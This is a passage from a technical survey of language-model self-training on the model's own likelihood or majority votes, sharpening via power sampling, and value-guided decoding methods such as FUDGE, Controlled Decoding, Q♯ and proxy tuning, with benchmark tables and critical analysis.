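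The comparison also assumes that the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, but the theorem counts only reward. If we include the bonus, the identity from the first section shows that the imitator falls short of the expert by exactly α times the KL divergence, which is at most 0.05 in this example. The trained policy always writes the same response, so it gets no bonus. If the expert gives each token of that response a probability of 0.9, the trained policy falls short by 105.

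The most important premise is that the expert's log-probability measures the true reward. If the model copies the expert perfectly, so that ε is zero, the theorem implies that the expert's most likely response is at least as good as the expert's average response. This follows immediately from the premise. For human authors, it means that their most predictable text is also their best, which the evidence on writing in the previous section contradicts. Before training a model on its own likelihood, someone would most want to know whether likelihood measures reward, but the theorem assumes that it does.

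Finally, errors on text that no expert would write matter more in training than in ranking existing answers. Reinforcement learning reinforces any text that scores highly, so a model that overrates empty answers will learn to give them, even if its errors on ordinary text are tiny.

### Why a second round adds nothing

Li and colleagues point out that repeating the process cannot help. The trained policy is already optimal for the reward it was trained on, and it would also be optimal for a new reward extracted from it.

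This argument applies when training has no KL penalty and runs to the optimum. With a penalty of β = α, and with the reward and reference updated to the latest model each round, every round squares the probabilities again. In the two-token model, the probability of *ba* rises from 0.36 to 0.42, then 0.51, then 0.68. The extra rounds change the probabilities but not the ranking of the responses, so a wrong answer that starts out more likely than the right one becomes even more likely relative to it.

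### An experiment on mathematics

Li and colleagues tested self-training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. They trained it on the MATH training problems, using rewards from a frozen copy of the model. The table gives accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.0 | 20.4 |
| AMC | 42.3 | 49.4 |
| MATH500 | 63.0 | 67.4 |
| Minerva | 12.1 | 22.8 |
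| OlympiadBench | 28.4 | 34.2 |
| Average | 33.0 | 38.8 |

An average gain of 5.8 points without an answer key is useful, but it only weakly supports the theorem. The experiment included a KL penalty of weight 0.01, which the theorem leaves out. It also used the same declining token weights as the Multifaceted-Bench test, so an arithmetic mistake late in a solution hardly affects the reward. The training must have worked mainly by changing how solutions begin.

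How a response begins can matter a good deal. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a different model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and a version trained on problems with known answers. Training raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Just forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

The one pair of solutions that Li and colleagues print also suggests that the model changed its approach. The original model answered a question about the roots of a cubic by writing Python code and making up the code's output, and it never reached an answer. After training, the model factorised the cubic and solved the problem. Giving up this use of code could improve many scores even if the reward didn't measure the quality of the mathematics.

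Ding (2026) notes in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that even random rewards can improve some base models, citing Shao and colleagues (2025), who reported such gains in the same Qwen family. Random rewards carry no information about the answer, so improvement alone doesn't show that the endogenous reward is informative. Li and colleagues report no runs with random rewards or other model families, so their experiment can't show whether the gains came from information in the endogenous reward.

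The baseline also depends heavily on the sampling method. Karan and Du measured the same untrained model at 49.6% on MATH500 with ordinary sampling and 69.0% at a low temperature. The second score is slightly above the 67.4% that Li and colleagues reached by training, but the prompts and settings differed, so this isn't a direct comparison.

### Sharpening by choosing and resampling

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the term sharpening for moving a model towards responses that it already scores highly. They explain that this could help, even though it adds no information, because computing the probability of a given response is easy but finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case. A model may therefore recognise a good response that it rarely produces, and training can make that response easy to produce.

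In their simplest test, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses and kept the most likely one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often did better than greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. For Phi-3.5-mini on maths problems, correct responses had noticeably higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Fine-tuning models on the selected responses made some of the improvement permanent.

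Choosing from a small sample helps exclude rare degenerate responses, even if they would score higher than a typical long solution. A response with a probability of one in a thousand appears among 50 samples only about 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning, however, can find such a response once and then reinforce it.

Karan and Du tried to sample directly from a power of the model's distribution, without training. Their method builds a response in blocks of 192 tokens:

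1. Extend the text by one block, sampling at a low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Keep the new version with a probability that depends on how the powered probabilities of the two versions compare, corrected for how easily the sampler writes each one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times before adding the next block.

This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation, although *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler that draws from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster. The table gives accuracy with the fourth power, which worked best. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and the GRPO models were trained on maths problems with known answers.

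| Model | Test | Ordinary | Low temperature | Fourth power | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

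These gains are impressive for a method that uses no reference answers. On MATH500, lowering the sampling temperature alone accounts for 63 to 77% of them. The remaining 3 to 8 points come from sharpening whole responses.

The responses did not get shorter, and those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B grew from an average of 600 tokens to 679. With ten rewrites per block, the sampler probably tries only texts similar to an ordinary solution, so it may perform well partly because it never reaches the short texts that a full search would find.

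Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on newer models. On MATH500, power sampling improved three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points over sampling at a temperature of 0.6. These gains are close to the lower end of those Karan and Du found over low-temperature sampling, so the results are compatible. But on AIME, which is harder, power sampling did not consistently help. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

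Training with known answers raised the same model's MATH500 score from 71.1% to 84.4%, compared with 73.5% for power sampling. Zhang and colleagues recovered 90.5% of the AIME gain by using the trained model's choice at only about 4% of tokens, where it and the original model disagreed about the most likely token. Most of the trained model's advantage therefore came from a small number of token choices that sharpening did not reproduce.

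### Rewarding confidence

Other methods reward a model for confidence in its current answers. Intuitor, for example, rewards self-certainty, which is high when the model concentrates its next-token probabilities on a few tokens. These methods usually compute the reward from the model being trained, whereas Li and colleagues keep the scoring model frozen.

The average of log π over responses sampled from π is minus the entropy of π. Rewarding a model's current log-probability therefore reverses the entropy bonus of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and rewards the model for being less random. Any policy that always gives the same response earns the maximum reward, however unlikely that response was under the starting model. The starting model still influences where training ends up, but the reward does not depend on it.

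*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with about 17,000 maths problems, and found that each failed in a recognisable way.

| Reward for a response | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Product of its token probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |
| Average negative entropy per token | Repetitive text |
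| Self-certainty | Gradual decline |
| 1 if its final answer matches the majority of samples, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |

Majority voting has an advantage over likelihood because it adds up all the solutions that reach the same answer. In an example from the previous section, ten wordings of a correct answer had a probability of 0.06 each, and a wrong answer with one wording had 0.2. A majority vote would usually pick the correct answer. Squaring the probabilities favors the wrong answer, giving it a weight of 0.040 against a combined 0.036 for the ten correct wordings.

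With a KL penalty of weight β, one complete round of training on a fixed majority vote multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes and its probability keeps rising, the model ends up giving that answer every time, even if it is wrong.

At first, training on majority votes worked as well as training on the real answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. He and colleagues varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, and nearly every setting eventually failed. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

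### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 training problems, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. In one run they chose 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became confident in those wrong answers, but its accuracy on other problems improved.

They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. Ding offers a more detailed explanation, using a mathematical model in which N problems share one parameter, such as a bias towards a particular answer. Each problem receives 1/N of the updates, so its own preference strengthens more slowly as N grows. Every update affects the shared bias, so it grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N.

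With few problems, the trained model settles on a separate answer to each before the bias has grown enough to matter, but with many, the bias has time to dominate and the model ends up giving every problem the same answer. With three votes per problem, a small bias grows only while the typical majority answer has a probability below 79%. In Ding's model, if all the problems start above that level, their answers never collapse into one.

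Ding then trained a small Transformer on its own majority votes. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. Numerical predictions from the network's initial state ranked runs by risk but underestimated how often collapse happened, partly because the network's internal connections between problems changed during training.

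### When likelier answers are better

We can state exactly when a little sharpening helps. Let P be the chance that a response sampled from the model is correct. As we raise the power applied to whole responses slightly above 1, accuracy changes at the rate

P(1 − P) × (average log-probability of correct responses − average log-probability of incorrect ones).

Accuracy therefore improves if correct responses are more likely on average than incorrect ones, and gets worse if they are less likely. A few hundred graded responses are enough to check which case holds before training. Huang and colleagues' result for Phi-3.5-mini is one such check.

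The condition applies only to the first step. Suppose a model refuses to answer with probability 0.2, gives the correct response with probability 0.15, and otherwise writes one of 650 wrong responses with probability 0.001 each. On average, correct responses are much more likely than incorrect ones. Squaring the probabilities and renormalizing raises accuracy from 15% to 36%, because it nearly eliminates the 650 rare mistakes. Raising them to the fourth power instead gives an accuracy of only 24%, and as the power grows further, the probability of refusing approaches 1. This may partly explain why a moderate power worked best for Karan and Du, and why Mittal and colleagues got better results by stopping early.

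A good average over many problems can also hide failures on individual ones. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, and in 22 cases training only strengthened the model's initial answer, right or wrong. When Zhang et al. tested Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH500, power sampling solved 400 of 500 problems at least once in eight attempts, while standard sampling solved 408. Power sampling had higher average accuracy mostly because it solved the same problems more reliably. There is less to gain on hard problems, where wrong answers are often the more likely ones. Mittal et al. found that beam search and power sampling both did worse than standard sampling with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME and another difficult competition.

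The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two similar conditions for training on low entropy. The model must already assign useful probability to good solutions, and its confidence must track correctness. If the second condition fails, the missing information has to come from outside the model.

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) had a model write out its reasoning, then rewarded it with the log-probability it gave to a reference answer supplied by someone else. On maths problems with checkable answers, this worked as well as or better than rewarding correct answers directly. On long answers that no program could check, it did about as well as supervised fine-tuning.

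## Steering text by adding learned values to the logits

A developer who can state a reward, such as a safety rating or a check on the final answer, can use it to steer a language model without retraining the model. In value-guided decoding, a second network estimates, from the unfinished text, the reward that will follow each possible next token. At each step, the decoding program adds these estimates to the language model's logits. The values come from outside the language model, and we know which reward they estimate.

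### The decoding rule

Let Q(s,a) be the value of adding token a to the text s, and let π_ref be the unchanged base model. For the next token, we want the probabilities p that maximise

Σ p(a) Q(s,a) − β KL(p ‖ π_ref).

This is the one-choice problem from the first section, with a penalty for departing from π_ref in place of the entropy bonus. The same argument gives the best policy:

π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β).

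Each new logit is therefore the old logit plus Q(s,a)/β, and the scorer only needs to get the differences between tokens right.

We can train Q to estimate either the expected reward, E[R], or the soft value, β log E[exp(R/β)]. Here R is the reward of the finished response, and E is an average over the ways the base model might finish the text after token a.

The soft value gives the exact optimum for the whole response. Its formula comes from working backwards with the soft Bellman equation, as before, but averaging over the base model's continuations. The expected reward gives the exact optimum for a narrower task, in which the program steers one token and the base model then finishes the response alone.

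For example, suppose β = 0.1 and the base model chooses between two tokens.

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Reward of the finished response | 0.5 | 1 or 0, equally often |
| Expected reward | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability after adding expected rewards | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Soft value | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Probability after adding soft values | 0.05 | 0.95 |

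The second token's soft value is 0.1 × log(0.5e¹⁰ + 0.5) = 0.93. It is close to 1 because the program can also steer the later token that decides between 1 and 0. If it steers that token too, the average reward is 0.60 when steering by expected rewards and 0.97 when steering by soft values. Subtracting the penalty leaves 0.59 and 0.77.

If a coin toss or a tool's output determined the reward instead, the soft formula would overvalue the second token, just as it overvalued the risky edit in the earlier software example.

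When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the soft value and the expected reward both depend only on the probability of success, P. Adding soft values multiplies a token's weight by 1 + P(e^(1/β) − 1), which is nearly proportional to P unless P is tiny. Adding expected rewards multiplies it by e^(P/β). At β = 0.1, raising P from 0.001 to 0.02 increases the weight 19-fold with soft values but only 1.2-fold with expected rewards. Raising P from 0.5 to 0.9 increases it 1.8-fold with soft values and 55-fold with expected rewards. Expected rewards therefore barely separate the options when all of them are poor and separate them too sharply when all of them are good.

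### Predicting the finished text

The simplest version of the rule multiplies each token's probability by P itself. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as sampling texts from the base model and discarding the failures. This version corresponds to a reward of zero for success and minus infinity for failure.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) used this version to control style and form. Yang and Klein trained a classifier on unfinished texts, labelling each by whether the finished text had the desired property. To save time, they scored only the base model's 200 most likely tokens.

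In one test, GPT2-Medium had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a line that had the right metre, rhymed, and ended a sentence. Yang and Klein trained a separate classifier for each requirement and added the logarithms of their probabilities to the logits. The steered model met all three requirements 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for the unsteered one. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic check only 45% of the time. In one completion that had to rhyme with "fear", the model followed the seventh syllable with "pretty clear" rather than "clear" alone, which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable.

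Predicting a property of the finished text from a fragment requires special training. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), which uses the method to control the difficulty of a chatbot's language, points out that ordinary text classifiers are unsuitable because they judge only the text they are given.

### Controlled Decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, extended this approach from yes-or-no properties to any reward on the finished response. Their scorer estimates the expected reward if the base model continues. They trained it in two ways:

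- CD-FUDGE samples complete responses from the base model and trains the scorer to predict the final reward from every fragment. A single response gives a noisy target, but the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average reward.
- CD-Q trains the score of each fragment towards the average of the scorer's own estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Only the finished response has the actual reward as its target. This method can use responses from any source, but it needs the base model's next-token probabilities.

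Despite its name, CD-Q learns the value of following the base model, not the optimal soft Q-function.

Token-wise steering adds the scores to the logits, as in the decoding rule. Block-wise steering samples K continuations of M tokens each from the base model, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats until the response ends. This resembles best-of-n sampling, which generates n complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With n = K, the two methods generate about the same amount of text, but block-wise steering lets the user start reading after the first block.

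Mudgal and colleagues used small PaLM 2 models for both the base model and the scorer. They measured how much reward each method gained at a given KL divergence from the base model, and considered only divergences below 10 because policies tend to overfit the reward beyond that point.

The first reward was the length of a chat response, which a program can measure without error. Block-wise CD-Q with K = 6 produced about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. Token-wise steering produced longer responses than DPO or IPO, a related method of preference training, at the same divergence. Block-wise CD-FUDGE did worse than block-wise CD-Q, probably because its length predictions were much noisier.

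The next reward came from a model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Token-wise steering improved little on the baselines. Block-wise steering helped substantially and did much better than PPO and IPO, but didn't match best-of-n. On summaries of Reddit posts, block-wise CD-Q again did better than IPO and worse than best-of-n.

Weak scorers probably explain part of this gap. On held-out comparisons of finished responses, each scorer identified the preferred response 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. Best-of-n uses the reward model directly and scores only finished responses.

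Several further experiments tested the advantages of keeping the scorer separate:

- Steering for helpfulness and harmlessness also made responses longer. Adding a negative score for length prevented this without any retraining, although the win rate fell.
- Scorers trained for one PaLM 2 model worked about as well as best-of-n on other PaLM 2 models.
- Larger blocks, up to 32 tokens, generally gave better results than smaller ones.
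- Steering a DPO model with K = 8 gave about the same win rate and divergence as steering the original model with K = 32.

With the same number of samples, block-wise CD-Q produced longer responses than DPO followed by best-of-n. On helpfulness and harmlessness, a DPO model did equally well with block-wise CD-Q or best-of-n at K = 4.

### From expected rewards to soft values

Other methods differ mainly in what their scorers learn and which texts they learn from. Mudgal and colleagues describe Snell and colleagues' implicit language Q-learning as a closely related method that learns values from a fixed dataset with a different objective. Like Controlled Decoding, value-augmented sampling (2024) uses the expected reward under the base model.

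Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, replaced the expected reward with the soft value. Their scorer learns the whole distribution of rewards that the base model would earn from a given text, from which one can compute the soft value for any β. For problems with right and wrong answers, this distribution is just the probability of success. Training alternates between four steps:

1. The current steered model writes the first part of a response.
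2. At a random point, the base model takes over and finishes it.
3. The final reward becomes a training target for every fragment after the switch.
4. The updated scorer steers the next round.

The scorer is therefore trained on the kinds of text that steering produces, but its targets still describe the base model's continuations. Two rounds were enough in practice.

Zhou and colleagues prove that steering by expected rewards can lead to the wrong choice even with a perfect scorer. In their example, a left branch always earns 0.1, while on the right branch the base model earns 1 with 5% probability and 0 otherwise, for an expected reward of 0.05. As β approaches zero, steering by expected rewards therefore always goes left and earns 0.1, while steering by soft values goes right and earns 1.

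They also argue that the expected-reward policy can move further from the base model in this example, but their calculation counts only the choice of branch. Reaching the reward of 1 also requires a continuation that the base model picks 5% of the time, which adds log 20, or about 3.0, to the soft policy's KL divergence. The soft policy therefore has the smaller total KL divergence only if the base model picks the left branch less than a twentieth as often as the right one.

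The table compares the two kinds of value on maths problems, using a scorer with about 1 billion parameters.

| Base model | Test | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, expected reward | Accuracy, soft value | KL, expected reward | KL, soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH500 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
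| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.80 | 8.69 |

Steering with soft values improved accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.2 points over steering with expected rewards, but it cut the divergence by at least half. This fits the calculation above, in which expected rewards greatly exaggerate differences between tokens that all have good prospects. With stronger steering, the expected-reward policy's divergence rose steeply, and its accuracy eventually fell below the unsteered model's.

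A small scorer can also improve a much larger model. A 1-billion-parameter scorer raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on MATH500 from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter scorer raised it to 64.1%.

### Proxy tuning

Two existing language models can take the place of a scorer. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, add to a large model's logits the difference between the logits of a small fine-tuned model and the same small model before fine-tuning:

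new logits = large base + small tuned − small base.

If fine-tuning made the small model soft-optimal for some reward, its fine-tuned logits minus its original logits equal Q/β up to a constant in each state. DPO uses the same log-ratio as an implicit reward, but here it steers a different model. The reward doesn't have to be specified, because it is whatever the fine-tuning favoured.

The table shows results for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The small models had 7 billion, and the last column gives results for the official chat version of the large model.

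| Test | Small tuned model | Large base model | Proxy-tuned | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (win rate) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K (accuracy) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Proxy tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the base model and its chat version across five measures. It closed only 53% of the gap on GSM8K but outperformed the chat version on the open-ended TruthfulQA questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing only the logits may preserve knowledge that ordinary fine-tuning damages.

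We might expect the weaker result in mathematics because the soft values come from the small model. As with DPO's token scores, a good first step gets a low value if the small model usually fails to finish the solution, even if the large model could finish it easily. On programming problems, adding a larger base model usually didn't improve on the small tuned model alone. With a 70-billion-parameter base model, the combination scored 50.6% on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, compared with 53.6% for the small tuned model and 67.6% for a large model tuned directly on code.

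The three models must share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this requirement by applying the formula to bytes instead of tokens. Its proxy-tuned Llama 3.1 consistently did better than both the large base model and the small tuned one.

Subtracting logits doesn't always transfer the effect of training. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) defines contrastive decoding as amplifying the difference between any preferred model and any weaker one. That difference reflects everything that distinguishes the two models, including their size and style.

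### One correction for closed models

Companies often sell access to a model without releasing its weights. Liu and colleagues used proxy tuning to improve GPT-3.5's answers about recent events, even though they could see the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens at each step.

Many services also let customers add a fixed number to any token's logit. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learn one such number for every token in the vocabulary and apply the same numbers at every step. The ideal correction, the soft value divided by β, depends on the text so far. A fixed correction is exact only if the differences between tokens' soft values are the same in every context.

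To estimate each token's correction, the method samples responses from the model, picks random positions, and credits the token at each position with exp(reward/β) divided by its probability there. The division stops common tokens from getting more credit just because they occur more often. The correction is the logarithm of the token's average credit, with some smoothing for rare tokens.

On MATH, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 30.3% to 33.1%. The learned values made mathematical formatting, digits and the marker that ends a solution more likely, and made restating the question less likely. They seem to have helped the model present and finish solutions more than they helped it reason. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 22% to 29%, but the test used only 45 questions, so the uncertainty was about 13 points either way.

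Cohen and colleagues also used the method to shorten answers. It reduced the average length from 941 to 864 tokens, while fine-tuning reduced it to 466. When they rewarded brevity more strongly, the model stopped too early and accuracy fell. A fixed correction favours ending the response by the same amount everywhere, whether the model is writing a necessary step of a derivation or padding.

### Errors on unfinished text

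A reward model trained on complete responses can score partial responses inaccurately. ARGS, an earlier steering method, applies such a model directly to partial responses. Transfer Q* instead has the language model write several tokens ahead before scoring a candidate, which takes a lot of compute and gives highly variable results. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with scorers trained on partial responses.

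On general instructions, the unsteered Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.8 on a separate reward model. Steering with ARGS lowered the score to −9.6, and steering with Transfer Q* lowered it to −2.9. Steering with a scorer trained to predict the final reward from every fragment raised the score from 1.8 to 3.1.

Hu and colleagues raised it further, to 5.5, by requiring only that the scorer's average over all fragments of a response equal the final reward. This leaves the scorer freer to distinguish good fragments from bad ones, but its outputs no longer have to be values in the usual sense. A scorer that gave zero to every unfinished fragment and put the whole total on the finished response would meet the requirement but be useless for steering. The method works because the network tends to learn useful scores even though the requirement doesn't guarantee them, as with DPO's token scores.

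They then tested which tokens need steering by using the scorer only where the base model's next-token entropy exceeded a threshold. Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens usually gave the best results. Steering the same number of tokens at random positions worked less well, and steering only the earliest tokens worked well only for safety.

Many tokens can be left alone because a modest difference in Q/β barely changes the probabilities when the base model strongly prefers one token. If the base model gives one token a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001, a difference of 1 in favor of the less likely token raises its probability only to about 0.003. More surprisingly, steering every token often made responses worse. With exact soft values, steering everywhere would give the best balance of reward and penalty, so errors in the scorer are a likely cause. Increasing the strength of steering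 at every token also sometimes reduced the reward, while steering fewer tokens allowed a higher strength.

With 20 to 40% of tokens steered, Qwen3 base models matched or exceeded the official instruction-tuned versions on most benchmarks. Llama 3 base models matched their instruction-tuned versions on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty, apparently because their text was less fluent. The reward models used to train the scorer and grade the responses came from the same Skywork series, so both may give high scores to responses that people would not prefer. A check with GPT-4o found the same relative trends among the steering and search methods.

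### Blocking tokens instead of reweighting them

The exponential in the decoding rule can magnify a scorer's mistakes. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every value is wrong by at most η, the probability of a group of tokens can change by as much as tanh(η/2β). At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 can change that probability by 46 percentage points.

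Their alternative keeps the base model's relative probabilities but blocks any token after which the estimated chance of a safe response falls below a threshold c. The program samples a few candidates and accepts the first one that passes. If none passes, it takes the candidate with the highest estimate. A small error in the estimate then matters only for tokens near the threshold.

Filtering also limits unnecessary interference. Suppose the base model answers a prompt safely with probability p and the values are exact. The chance that a response that would have been safe ever falls below the threshold is then at most

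(c/(1 − c)) × ((1 − p)/p).

For p = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the bound is 4.8%. It holds because the estimated chance of safety does not drift up or down on average under the base model, so it rarely falls low before a safe ending. The guarantee fails with learned values, and Einbinder and colleagues restore control by choosing the threshold on a held-out set of safe responses.

On three datasets, filtering kept responses closer to the base model's than other steering methods did at similar levels of safety. On PKU-SafeRLHF, filtering raised the share of harmless responses from 76% to 93.5%, while Controlled Decoding reached 79.5%. The same language model labeled the training data for safety and graded the results, so the filter may have partly learned that model's mistakes.

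A test with random noise added to the scorer is less convincing. Filtering remained safer than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, but Controlled Decoding used a steering weight of only 1/β = 0.2. Since accurate values lie between 0 and 1, this weight changes the odds between two tokens by at most 22%, and it also shrinks the effect of any noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, noise reduced safety more for filtering than for Controlled Decoding, but filtering had started much higher and fell to 85% at one noise level.

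### Cost and repeated sampling

Token-wise steering evaluates many possible tokens for each token generated. A scorer can output values for the whole vocabulary at once or take each candidate as a separate input. Zhou and colleagues found that scoring candidates separately was about one percentage point more accurate, but the number of evaluations then grows with the number of candidates.

The same computation could instead pay for more complete responses. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, Zhou and colleagues compared steering with using the same scorer to choose among eight finished solutions:

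| Method | Unsteered model | Steered model |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| Best of eight, by score | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Vote among eight, weighted by score | 59.2 | 60.6 |

Choosing the best of eight solutions helped far more than steering one, and steering all eight added nothing further. But a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer, gained 1.4 points from steering. The scorer seems more useful for judging finished solutions than for guiding unfinished ones, at least for a user who can generate eight samples.

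Sparse steering improves the trade-off between quality and compute. Hu and colleagues found that steering about 20% of tokens usually matched best-of-8 with around a quarter of the compute. Combining sparse steering with best-of-n needed three to six times fewer passes through the language model than best-of-n alone for the same quality, although the scorer used extra memory.

Agents work in steps, which provide natural points for intervention. *KARL* (2026), from Databricks AI Research, describes a search agent that repeatedly queries a document collection before answering. A 4-billion-parameter value model learned to predict, from any point in a search, whether the final answer would be correct. At each step the agent wrote two candidates, such as two search queries, and the program kept the one with the higher value. The program ran several searches in parallel and combined their answers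 in a weighted vote.

This is block-wise steering with K = 2. When only correct answers are rewarded, the candidate with the higher chance of success also has the higher soft value, so it doesn't matter here which of the two kinds of value is used.

On BrowseComp-Plus, which asks for a single entity that fits several clues, the method reached 70.4%. An ordinary run of the same agent scored 57.0%, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of better steps from that of repeated searches. The weighted vote beat an unweighted one, so the value model contributed something beyond repetition. Picking the answer with the highest value worked less well than voting. Voting requires short answers that a program can match, and for long reports the same team had the agent read several drafts and write a new one.

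### What the base logits were missing

An improvement from steering doesn't by itself prove that the pretrained model's logits lacked the wanted values. The logits might rank the tokens correctly but differ by too little, in which case lowering the sampling temperature would help as much as adding a learned scorer. Zhou and colleagues sampled their unsteered models at a temperature of 0.8, so a lower temperature might have produced part of the improvement in their maths results.

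One of their other experiments rules out this explanation. It uses Bachmann and Nagarajan's planning task, in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model must write the path to a given goal. Ordinary next-token training taught the model to pick a first step at random and then follow that path to its end, so with five paths it was right about a fifth of the time. Sharpening can't help a model that gives all five first steps equal probability, because equal probabilities stay equal when raised to any power.

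REINFORCE and a variant of DPO did no better than this random choice, and DPO's accuracy fell to zero because it made both correct and incorrect paths less likely. Adding learned values brought accuracy close to 100%, whether the scorer learned expected rewards or soft values. The right first step has a high value in this task, and a perfect next-token predictor's logits would have reflected that, but the trained model's logits did not.

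The scorer's estimates may still rely on information from the base model. Einbinder and colleagues trained a three-layer network to score safety from the base model's hidden states, and its predictions were accurate enough to steer the model. But they needed responses labelled safe or unsafe to train the network to pick out the relevant patterns.
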